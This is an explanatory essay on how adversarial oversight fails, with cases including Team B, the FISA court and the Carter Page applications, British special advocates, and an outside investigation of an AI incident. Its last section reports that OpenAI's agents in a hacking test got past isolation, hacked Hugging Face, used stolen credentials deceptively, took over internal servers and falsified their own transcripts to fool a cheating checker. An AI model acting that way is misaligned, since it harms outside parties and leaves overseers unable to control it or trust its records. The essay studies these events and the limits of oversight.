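# How adversarial oversight fails: capture, formalism, information withholding and political override, and the safeguards against them

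## What adversarial review is and four ways it fails

Adversarial review is a check assigned to find faults in a plan, system or claim, not to help it through. The reviewer can be a red team (a group that plays the enemy or attacks a system to find its weaknesses), a lawyer for the opposing side, an outside auditor, or an inspector general (an official who investigates a government department from within). Companies that build AI models also rely on such checks, both from their own red teams and from third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its safety practices.

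The Catholic Church had an early version of adversarial review. From 1587, an official known as the devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, and might claim, for instance, that every miracle credited to the candidate was a fraud. Most of the people deciding, including the Pope, leaned towards the candidate, so someone had to argue the other side. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who tells this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), says the Church dropped the post in 1983, when it streamlined the route to sainthood.

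An adversarial reviewer does well by finding faults, including ones that nobody thought to list. An adviser, by contrast, wants the plan to work and does well when it does, while a routine inspector only checks the items on a prepared list. In practice these roles overlap, and an audit can be routine or adversarial depending on whether the auditor only completes a checklist or also searches for other faults. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* is a 2003 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. It defined red teams broadly enough to include devil's advocates, on the grounds that all such work challenges an organisation's norms.

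Micah Zenko, in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, distinguishes "vulnerability probes", which try to break into a building or computer network, from "decision-support" red teaming, which attacks the reasoning behind a plan. In his experience, leaders tolerate criticism of how their organisation operates far more readily than criticism of the ideas behind it. Nearly all of them praise dissent in the abstract, but very few cultivate it. Employees left to themselves mostly keep quiet, which is much of the case for making fault-finding somebody's job.

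### The steps of a review

A review has five steps. Someone appoints and pays the reviewer. The reviewer gets information about the reviewed body, the organisation whose plan, system or conduct is under examination. The reviewer then runs a test or builds an opposing case, and reports the findings. Finally, the decision-maker, whoever has the power to act on the findings, responds by changing the plan, rejecting the findings or doing nothing. The decision-maker is sometimes the reviewed body itself, as when a company commissions a test of its own product.

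Adversarial review can fail even after the reviewers have found real weaknesses. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012) examined the teams that attack the US military's own networks for practice. The teams did not report effectively on the weaknesses they found or on their own infiltration, and the organisations they had attacked left some of the weaknesses unfixed.

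### Where the four failures strike

Information withholding disrupts the second step. The reviewed body, or someone above it, denies the reviewer the records, people, systems or time needed to reach a sound finding. Even an able and honest reviewer can then miss a fault because the evidence is in files it never saw. An outsider can check whether the report lists what the reviewer asked for and did not get. Without that list, nobody outside can tell whether the reviewer found nothing because there was no fault or because it lacked the evidence.

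Capture usually begins earlier, with the appointment. Selection, pay, access or career prospects can lead the reviewer to serve the interests of the reviewed body or of whoever made the appointment. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to round a doubtful number down. Outsiders seldom see the motive, but they can compare results. If a second checker with no tie to either party keeps getting worse results when reviewing the same material, the first was probably too lenient.

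Formalism is a defect of the test. The review takes place and satisfies the rule, but the way it is designed or conducted makes it very unlikely to find a serious fault. A good indicator of formalism is a test plan with no criteria for failure.

The idea owes much to Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, whose 1994 pamphlet *The audit explosion* criticised the spread of auditing through public and private life. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Power (1999) argued that the demands people place on audits do not fit well with what audits can do, and that audits often harm the organisations that undergo them. Critics such as Josephine Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, disputed this view. Power (2021) himself allowed, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's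 values and may even enhance them.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied the same problem in civil rights law. Her 1992 article, as summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, starts from the US Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. This left employers to decide what the word meant and to measure their own compliance. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) describes how courts came to defer to "symbolic compliance", meaning policies and offices that display attention to the law, whether or not they change how an employer treats anyone.

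Political override happens at the last step, when those in power set aside the finding, change the rule or remove the reviewer without answering the finding on its merits. Those in power may be a company's management as well as a government. An outsider can see that the plan went ahead or the reviewer lost the post, and that nobody published a reply to the finding.

Problems with the report itself, the fourth step, mostly come from one of these failures. A captured reviewer softens its own wording. Managers who use redaction (removing material from a report before publication) to hide an awkward finding have overridden it. The failures also reinforce each other, since a reviewer who gets few documents may be able to do little more than complete the formal steps. They occur in settings as different as secret court hearings, pollution control in Gujarat, mock attacks on nuclear plants and the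 testing of AI models.

### Honest error and open disagreement

Adversarial review has failed if different facts could not have changed its finding, even when the finding happens to be right. A wrong finding does not prove that the review failed, because a reviewer with full access, no stake in the outcome and a hard test can still misread the evidence. If different facts could have changed the finding, the mistake is an honest error, and the remedy is better evidence or a second look.

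Decision-makers can also reject a finding without overriding the review, because they answer for the whole plan and sometimes the reviewer's objection is sound but small. After the Church abolished its devil's advocate, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. According to Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health, it heard him out and then judged his argument irrelevant. A decision-maker is entitled to do that. Rejection differs from override when the decision-maker answers the objection itself and records the reasons, so that others can later judge the answer.

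### Team B

A Cold War dispute shows how hard these lines can be to draw. Every year the CIA's director sent the President an official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the intelligence agencies, thought these estimates had underrated Soviet progress, and in August 1975 its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford. William Colby, then the CIA's director, delayed this by asking the board to study an estimate that was still being prepared. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

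The fullest official account is *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Bush's representatives arranged and monitored the exercise, but members of the advisory board helped form the outside panels and took an active part in choosing their members. There were three panels, though people usually speak of one "Team B". Two dealt with technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard scholar Richard Pipes, dealt with what Moscow wanted its weapons for. All three used the same data as the government's analysts.

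The panels fared very differently. On the technical questions, the two sides exchanged views, and the committee thought the outsiders were clearly useful. The panel on Soviet objectives had little exchange with the agencies' analysts on the broad issues. It also spent much of its effort attacking estimates from earlier years, although the agreed task was to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Its members came from a single segment of opinion, and the committee concluded that the panel's make-up had "predetermined" the outcome. The committee also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. Someone then leaked a garbled account of the affair to the press.

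Senator Gary Hart went further than the committee. He wrote in his separate view that the exercise was camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate, and that it stifled balanced opinion. Two of his colleagues defended it. Daniel Patrick Moynihan found the panel's slant unsurprising, because finding out why past estimates went wrong means asking people who disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962, he said, might have called on those who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. He added that any panel will look biased to the people it criticises. Malcolm Wallop said the estimates had been out of touch with the Soviet build-up for ten years in a row, while dissenters inside the agencies got "little footnotes".

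The argument over Team B has never really been settled. Pipes's own defence, *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years afterwards, presents the episode as part of the American turn away from mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side could win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the report with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and with exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) challenges the claim, prominent in the Team B report, that Moscow was seeking the ability to strike first against US forces. Podvig judged that even a theoretical first-strike capability probably could not have brought the Soviets any tangible political gain, because the outcome of an attack was so uncertain and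 the rest of the American deterrent so strong.

Capture by the appointing body may explain part of the failure, but not all of it. The board already believed the estimates were too low and helped pick people who agreed, but it also helped choose the technical panels, which worked well. The results probably differed because data on hardware can change minds on either side, whereas the same missiles fit several theories of what the Kremlin wanted. When the evidence is that ambiguous, the choice of panel largely determines the conclusion.

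The committee declined to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop called this illogical, arguing that no one can rate an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He has a point about estimates, but he is less convincing about procedures, because one exercise produces only one answer and a badly built panel can be right by luck. Similarly, Podvig's criticism does not settle whether the panel was captured, because an even-handed panel could have made the same mistake.

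The committee recommended that estimates state differences of judgment openly, along with the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each reading. An agency that did this could override a Team B, and later readers could still see why.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

An experiment gives some support to Moynihan's case for choosing known sceptics. In 1998 Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began to test whether an appointed critic is as effective as a real one. As she describes the experiment in Spirituality & Health, four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed an injury claim by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing among eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages each person saw from the others were programmed. In one condition, everyone agreed.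 In the other two, one person argued for a high award in exactly the same words, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced the real dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and weighed both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their initial position.

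*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate is more effective when the group knows what the advocate really believes. Participants worked on a management problem through eight rounds of scripted discussion with either a real dissenter or one of three devil's advocates: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to hold it. They then proposed solutions, which were measured by number and quality. The real dissenter produced better results than any of the devil's advocates, who did not differ from one another. Assigning the role was therefore enough to lose the benefit of dissent, even when the advocate believed the position. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a role-player differently because they cannot persuade someone to give up a position that is part of a role.

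Other research is more favorable to devil's advocacy and suggests that an assigned critic is better than none, though less effective than a real dissenter. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Michael Roberto (2012) reports that groups solving a mystery did much better when one member had the job of questioning assumptions. These results mostly fit with Nemeth's, because she mainly compared devil's advocates with real dissenters, while they compare an assigned critic with no critic at all. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested both approaches in one study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. They found that real differences of opinion did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from seeking only the information that suited them.

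It is less certain how far this applies to institutions. Nemeth's dissenters typed scripted lines and had no evidence to produce, whereas a red team that has broken into a vault has shown the weakness whether or not anyone thinks it is sincere. The experiments apply most directly to what Zenko calls decision-support work, where the reviewer has only an argument. In that work, their results are in tension with the Senate's verdict on Team B. If conviction makes people think again, the appointing body ought to choose reviewers who already doubt the plan, which is roughly what the advisory board did. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted outside critiques to continue, but with panels drawn from a broad range of opinion and monitored more closely by whoever commissioned them. Such a panel could include convinced sceptics, but not only them.

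## Lawyers who oppose the government in secret hearings

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may secretly wiretap or search people it suspects of working for a foreign power. Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Normally only the government appears before the judge, and nobody argues the suspect's side. The suspect does not know about the hearing, since the surveillance would be useless if he did.

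An FBI agent starts an application by setting out the facts on a form. FBI supervisors and lawyers approve the form, and a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence drafts the application from what the agent supplies. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

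Judges also hear only one side when they approve ordinary police wiretaps. But a defendant may be able to challenge those in court later, whereas FISA orders have generally escaped such challenges, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The FISA court therefore depends heavily on the government's candour. Its rules require an application to contain all material facts, so the FBI has to disclose even those that weaken its own case.

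In November 2000 the court complained of errors in 75 counterterrorism applications. The FBI responded with the Woods Procedures, which require the agent to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in the application. A supervisor then checks the file. This is a reasonable way to catch unsupported statements, but it is much less likely to catch facts that the agent left out.

### The Carter Page applications

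In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, whom it suspected of acting for Russia. The FBI renewed it three times, each time before a different judge, for a total of about 11 months of surveillance. It relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer. Fusion GPS, an investigative firm in Washington, had hired him to look into Trump's ties with Russia.

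Inspectors later reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) lists at least 17 significant errors or omissions. Seven were in the first application and recurred in every renewal, and the renewals added ten more. Most were omissions of facts the FBI already had that weakened its case.

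One concerned Page's past work with another US government agency. The agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and he had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. An agency employee thought he had been candid about one of them. The FBI used his contacts with that officer as evidence against him. The Justice Department lawyer drafting the application asked whether Page had a relationship with the other agency, and the case agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope". The agency had told the FBI otherwise about a month earlier.

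The question came up again in 2017, after Page said in interviews that he had helped US agencies. An FBI supervisor wanted a definite answer before he signed the last renewal. An FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into the other agency's email and sent it to the supervisor, who then signed.

Another omission concerned Steele's main source, who gathered information for him through a network of contacts. In an FBI interview, this person contradicted key claims in Steele's reports, including that there was a "well-developed conspiracy" between the campaign and Russia. The last two renewals mentioned the interview but described the source only as "truthful and cooperative", which made it sound as though the source had supported Steele's claims. In July 2018 the Justice Department, still unaware of the contradictions, cited the interview to the court as corroboration.

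The inspectors found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents withheld facts on purpose, or that political bias motivated the decision to seek the orders, but they did not get satisfactory explanations either. They declined to guess whether the judges would have refused the orders if they had known everything. The review failed either way, because the judges could not weigh facts they had not been given.

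The department's one persistent sceptic was Stuart Evans, who oversaw the Office of Intelligence. He worried that someone linked to Hillary Clinton or the Democratic Party might be paying for Steele's research. Because he kept asking, the application included a footnote saying that the FBI "speculates" that the person who hired Steele wanted material to discredit Trump's campaign. Evans could press this point because he already suspected it, but nobody had told him that Steele's own source disagreed with Steele.

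### A wider audit

To learn whether the Page case was unusual, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General examined 29 of the 3,399 applications about Americans that the FBI had made over five years. The auditors chose the 29 by judgment rather than at random, from eight field offices, so the results do not give a reliable error rate for the rest. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of the 29. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported statements in each of the other 25, an average of about 20 per application.

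The FBI and the Justice Department then checked the 29 applications themselves and reported 209 errors in 27 of them to the court. They judged four errors material, meaning that these could have influenced the finding of probable cause, and said that none of the 209 had undermined the court's decisions. In one of the four, the application stated that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but the evidence showed that he had said it to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.

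Lawfare, a publication on national security law, published the counter-argument that these were mostly technical mistakes and that none affected a ruling. That is a fair description of much of what the audit found, including 42 wrong dates and many loose paraphrases. But the department that made the mistakes also judged how serious they were. More importantly, the auditors did not look for omissions of relevant information, which were the main problem in the Page case. An agent with a perfect file could therefore have passed the audit despite leaving out a crucial fact.

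### Outside lawyers for the court

Congress had already given the court a way to hear another view. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets it appoint an outside expert with a security clearance, usually a lawyer, as an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"). The presiding judges of the court and its appeal court choose a pool of at least five. A judge who thinks an application raises a novel or significant question of law must appoint one, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate. In other cases the judge may appoint one. The amicus sees the application, the legal precedents and anything else the judge thinks is relevant.

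An amicus can be very useful when the dispute is about what the law means, because the legal materials are all available. Factual omissions are harder for an amicus to catch. An application that leaves out a damaging interview raises no novel question of law and looks to the judge like an ordinary, well-supported request. None of the Page applications had an amicus, and judges have appointed few relative to the more than 7,000 FISA applications the FBI made between January 2015 and March 2020. Even an appointed amicus does not represent the target, cannot speak to him and has no general right to search the FBI's files.

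The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act made the next changes in 2024. It mainly concerned Section 702, the part of FISA under which agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The court approves the rules for this collection once a year. The Act requires the court to appoint an amicus for that review unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay, but the amicus may address only the issues the court identifies. The Act also requires lawyers chosen by the court to look for weaknesses in applications that target Americans. These lawyers bring criticism into ordinary cases, although they too start from what the government has submitted.

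Most of the public argument was about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages, which are collected when they write to a foreign target. The FBI can search without one, and an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, according to EIN Presswire's *With the Passage of RISAA, FISA 702 Reform Has Been Delayed*.

The same dispute blocked renewal in 2026. In April the House passed a bill extending Section 702 to 2029, but in June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* lists the bill's main surveillance provisions: monthly reviews of FBI searches for Americans' information, approval of those searches by FBI lawyers, and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. None of these provisions concerns the amici. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, and Congress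 had not renewed it by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), so no 2026 reauthorisation had changed the amici's role. Collection can continue until March 2027 because the law lets the court's last yearly approval remain in force until it expires.

### Special advocates in Britain

Britain goes further and provides a lawyer to represent the person shut out of the hearing. These lawyers, called special advocates, first appeared in the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that Parliament created in a 1997 Act to hear deportation cases involving national security. Secret evidence later raised a similar problem in lawsuits that accused the government or its intelligence agencies of wrongdoing. Ministers could already keep secret documents out of court by claiming public interest immunity, but then neither side could use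 them. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not hold closed hearings in ordinary damages claims unless Parliament allowed it. Parliament authorised such hearings in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

The UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, sets out the case for the change. The government said it was paying to settle claims it might have won, because it could defend itself only by revealing secrets. Immunity could also hurt claimants, because it might keep evidence of "disgraceful behaviour" from everyone on their side. A closed hearing at least puts the evidence before a judge and one opposing lawyer.

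The government first asks the court for permission to use the closed procedure. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, to represent the excluded person's interests. At this stage the advocate can talk freely with that person and their ordinary lawyers. The government then gives the secret material to the judge and the advocate. Once the advocate has seen it, the excluded person can only write to the advocate through the ordinary lawyers, and the advocate needs the court's permission to send back anything of substance.

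The government can object to what the advocate wants to ask the client. Since 2016, an informal arrangement has let advocates send their requests directly to government lawyers, who can agree to them without a judge. Every message must still pass a security check. In the closed hearing, the advocate challenges the evidence and can press for more disclosure. But a secret report might place the client at a meeting on a day when he has a hospital record showing he was somewhere else, and the advocate may never get permission to ask him about that day.

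JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, told the Ouseley review that the closed procedure is inherently unfair. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with defects in how the system works in practice. The Law Gazette reported that the disputed matters included staffing and training.

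The Act required a review as soon as reasonably practicable after June 2018. According to *Washed-up*, a comment by McCullough (2024), a leading special advocate, more than two and a half years passed before the government commissioned the review, another year before it published the finished report and a further year and a half before it replied. During the review, the advocates published their answer to the government's submission, but the submission itself remained unpublished (UK Human Rights Blog, *Secret Justice Review*, 2021).

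Ouseley was more favourable to the system, concluding that the Act was meeting its objectives and that the fears voiced in Parliament had generally not come true. He could not rule on JUSTICE's basic objection, because his remit covered how the Act worked and excluded whether Parliament should have allowed closed hearings at all. His conclusion is also compatible with the advocates' protest, since the Act can achieve its aim of getting secret evidence before a judge while leaving the advocates poorly equipped to contest that evidence.

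He made 20 recommendations. In the UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024), ministers agreed to seek rules that would formalise the 2016 arrangement, recognise a confidential channel between advocates and the people they represent, and let advocates file their own written challenges to the secret case. They refused to let advocates take part in settlement talks, arguing that the talks deal only with open matters and that an advocate's presence could put secrets at risk.

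The government also rejected a proposal for Northern Ireland that secret witness statements should reach advocates well before the hearing. Ouseley had wanted this so that advocates could seek further disclosure and, if they obtained it, take instructions from the client. The government replied that Northern Ireland has no general rule on exchanging statements in ordinary civil cases, and that secret witnesses were too rare to justify one. This is a weak reason, because a person shut out of the hearing, unlike an ordinary litigant, cannot hear a witness and tell the lawyer what is wrong with the testimony.

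### Does secrecy rule out real opposition?

The argument for restricting contact is that a question can reveal a secret. A lawyer who asks whether the client was in Istanbul in May tells him that somebody may have been watching. This is a good reason to block some questions but not to presume against contact in general, and the British government's lawyers have been agreeing to individual messages since 2016.

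Canada uses special advocates when it tries to deport people on security grounds. They too need a judge's permission to communicate once they have seen the secret file. But in *Harkat*, a 2014 case about a man the government wanted to deport as a terrorist, the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to grant permission liberally. They should refuse only when the government proves a real, rather than speculative, risk of harmful disclosure. The ruling shows that a legal system can keep its secrets and still require the government to justify an advocate's silence, though it does not prove that Canadian advocates catch more errors.

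FISA hearings are harder, because any contact with the target would reveal the surveillance. The opposing lawyer therefore cannot ask what the target knows. Page knew that he had helped another agency, and his remarks to the press prompted the supervisor's question in 2017. Yet secrecy does not explain why the Office of Intelligence had not learned what Steele's source told the FBI, since its lawyers prepared secret applications for the government and the FBI had the record of the interview. A cleared opponent with access to the investigators' files could have found the contradiction without speaking to Page.

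### The document nobody knows to ask for

Access to files is only useful if the files are complete or the reviewer knows what is missing. The later Page renewals mentioned the interview with Steele's source, so an alert opponent could have asked for the notes. But the first application also left out a secretly recorded conversation from September 2016. In it, George Papadopoulos, another campaign adviser, denied that anyone in the campaign was working with Russia or WikiLeaks on the release of hacked emails. A judge or an amicus reading the application would not have known to ask for the recording.

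These safeguards all depend on the government to supply the relevant documents. The supervisor checking a Woods file sees what the agent put there. An amicus sees what the judge considers relevant, and the judge knows mainly what the government has submitted. A British special advocate sees far more than the excluded person does, but still depends on the government's search of its own records. Better staffing and freer contact with the client would help the advocate answer the evidence, but would reveal a hidden document only if the client happened to know about it.

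Requiring investigators to keep and hand over everything reduces the problem. In 2008, after an intelligence service had destroyed its interview notes, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in a case brought by Adil Charkaoui that the service must keep such notes and give the judge all the information it holds on the person concerned. Investigators then no longer decide which facts are relevant, but someone in the service still has to assemble the file honestly.

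A reviewer who can search the records directly is in a stronger position. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General discovered the altered email because it had broad access to FBI and department documents. But its report came more than two years after the surveillance of Page ended, and the safeguard depends on an inspector general whom the President can remove.

Even a thorough review can miss something that nobody recorded. FBI staff are supposed to log each search for an American's messages among those collected under Section 702, so that auditors can check it. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly objected to filter tools that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that searches made with these tools therefore escaped both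 the audits and the yearly count.

Eight days after the ruling, a government fact sheet put the FBI's compliance rate on searches for Americans at 98.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. A rate based on logged searches excludes unlogged ones. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary of it by 13 September. In late October two senators complained that the ruling was still secret, so the public had to rely on press accounts of the court's findings.

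## The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Like lawyers in a secret hearing, outside investigators at an AI company depend on the other side's records, and the company can also refuse them access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave a small outside team access after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked its agents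 to the attack the next day and made this public on 21 July.

### Terms of the investigation

On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, would assess how its models had behaved. METR evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood works on AI safety. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the work at OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

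The investigators took no payment, in line with METR's standard policy, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI at first planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice. They worked there for six days in total, ending on 16 August.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal server that day, and the second because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the material the team read, however, dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed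 to the bad behaviour.

All other questions were out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how OpenAI had handled the incident. The terms also excluded similar episodes in training since May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The most important exclusion was probably OpenAI's handling of the incident. According to OpenAI, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages through an internal server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July staff shut the server down after finding that agents had taken it over. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack. These decisions fell within the agreed dates,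 but the agreed questions did not cover them.

OpenAI published these facts itself, conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check it. They could not say whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June.

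### How much evidence was missing

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They started with a selection of about 80 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. After they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the message board the agents had set up to communicate. The copy arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

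On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling everything would take much longer.

During the second visit, the team measured the gaps in the transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion.

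For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that looked for any agent that had used the main board during the incident. This produced almost 1,200 transcripts and brought the total to about 1,300. The team repeated its test and matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent, although six of the matches were less direct. The team estimated that it now had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

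Wijk and colleagues based all their charts and most of their analysis on this final set. They did not learn until the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the work had ended after two days, they would have had about a fifth of the transcripts and almost no time with the full message board.

The sampling test partly solves the problem of documents that nobody knows to ask for. An investigator who compares two sets of records can discover that something is missing without knowing what it is. A lawyer in a secret hearing seldom has a second set to compare. The test cannot show whether the message board itself was complete. The agents also communicated in other places, though the team thought those held only a small share of the relevant messages.

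### Altered records and a compromised reader

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, which they wrongly assumed would check their transcripts for cheating. All the false entries the team found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

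The message board had a similar weakness. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had enough control over OpenAI's systems that they could probably have deleted messages. The investigators thought deletion was unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and the team never saw an agent succeed. OpenAI attested that it had given the investigators unredacted transcripts, but a company can hand over everything it has and still leave its reviewer with incomplete evidence if the agents under investigation have tampered with the records.

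The team of three could not read all of the more than a thousand transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. All or nearly all of the other attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the team could not test because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

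The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

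The investigators checked what they could by hand, and they argue that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. They are surely right, but relying on AI meant that OpenAI's own model largely chose which passages they read. A model from another company might have made different mistakes, but models can share blind spots, and OpenAI would have had to trust a competitor's product with its secrets. A longer investigation with more people would have reduced the need to rely on AI models.

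The message count is fairly reliable because the team could produce it largely with simple text searches. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less reliable because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the agents' reasoning, and an earlier scan for deception had missed the falsified entries.

### Redactions, edits and the next invitation

OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the scope and terms of its work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The investigators state on the first page of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text says so. The marked redactions include some context about how the research model was trained and used. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version,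 so the published report paraphrases others.

A redaction statement is easy to write, and without one readers can't tell how much was removed. But the investigators could vouch only for their own conclusions, which did not cover why the agents behaved as they did. A redacted detail about training could therefore be unimportant to the report but matter a great deal to anyone trying to prevent another attack.

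OpenAI also sent feedback or changes on four occasions. Wijk and colleagues say they responded by making corrections and editing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They say in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies. While writing, they knew they might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their claims and conclusions.

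They were honest to say so, but readers cannot tell which passages they softened, if any. METR removed one reason to please OpenAI by refusing payment, but it still needed the company's goodwill because only OpenAI could give it access again. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Publishing OpenAI's comments with the confidential parts removed would have let readers judge the edits.

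### Was it independent?

Some critics objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI chose the dates, could redact the text and would decide whether to invite the team again, so in their view it gained credit for outside scrutiny without really submitting to it. Others complained that the team was far too small, or that a model involved in the attack should never have analysed the evidence. One argued that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when the terms kept them from studying how the agents' cooperation began.

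The outside investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, its researchers made time to answer their questions, and it supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. The investigators thought the broader data greatly improved the report.

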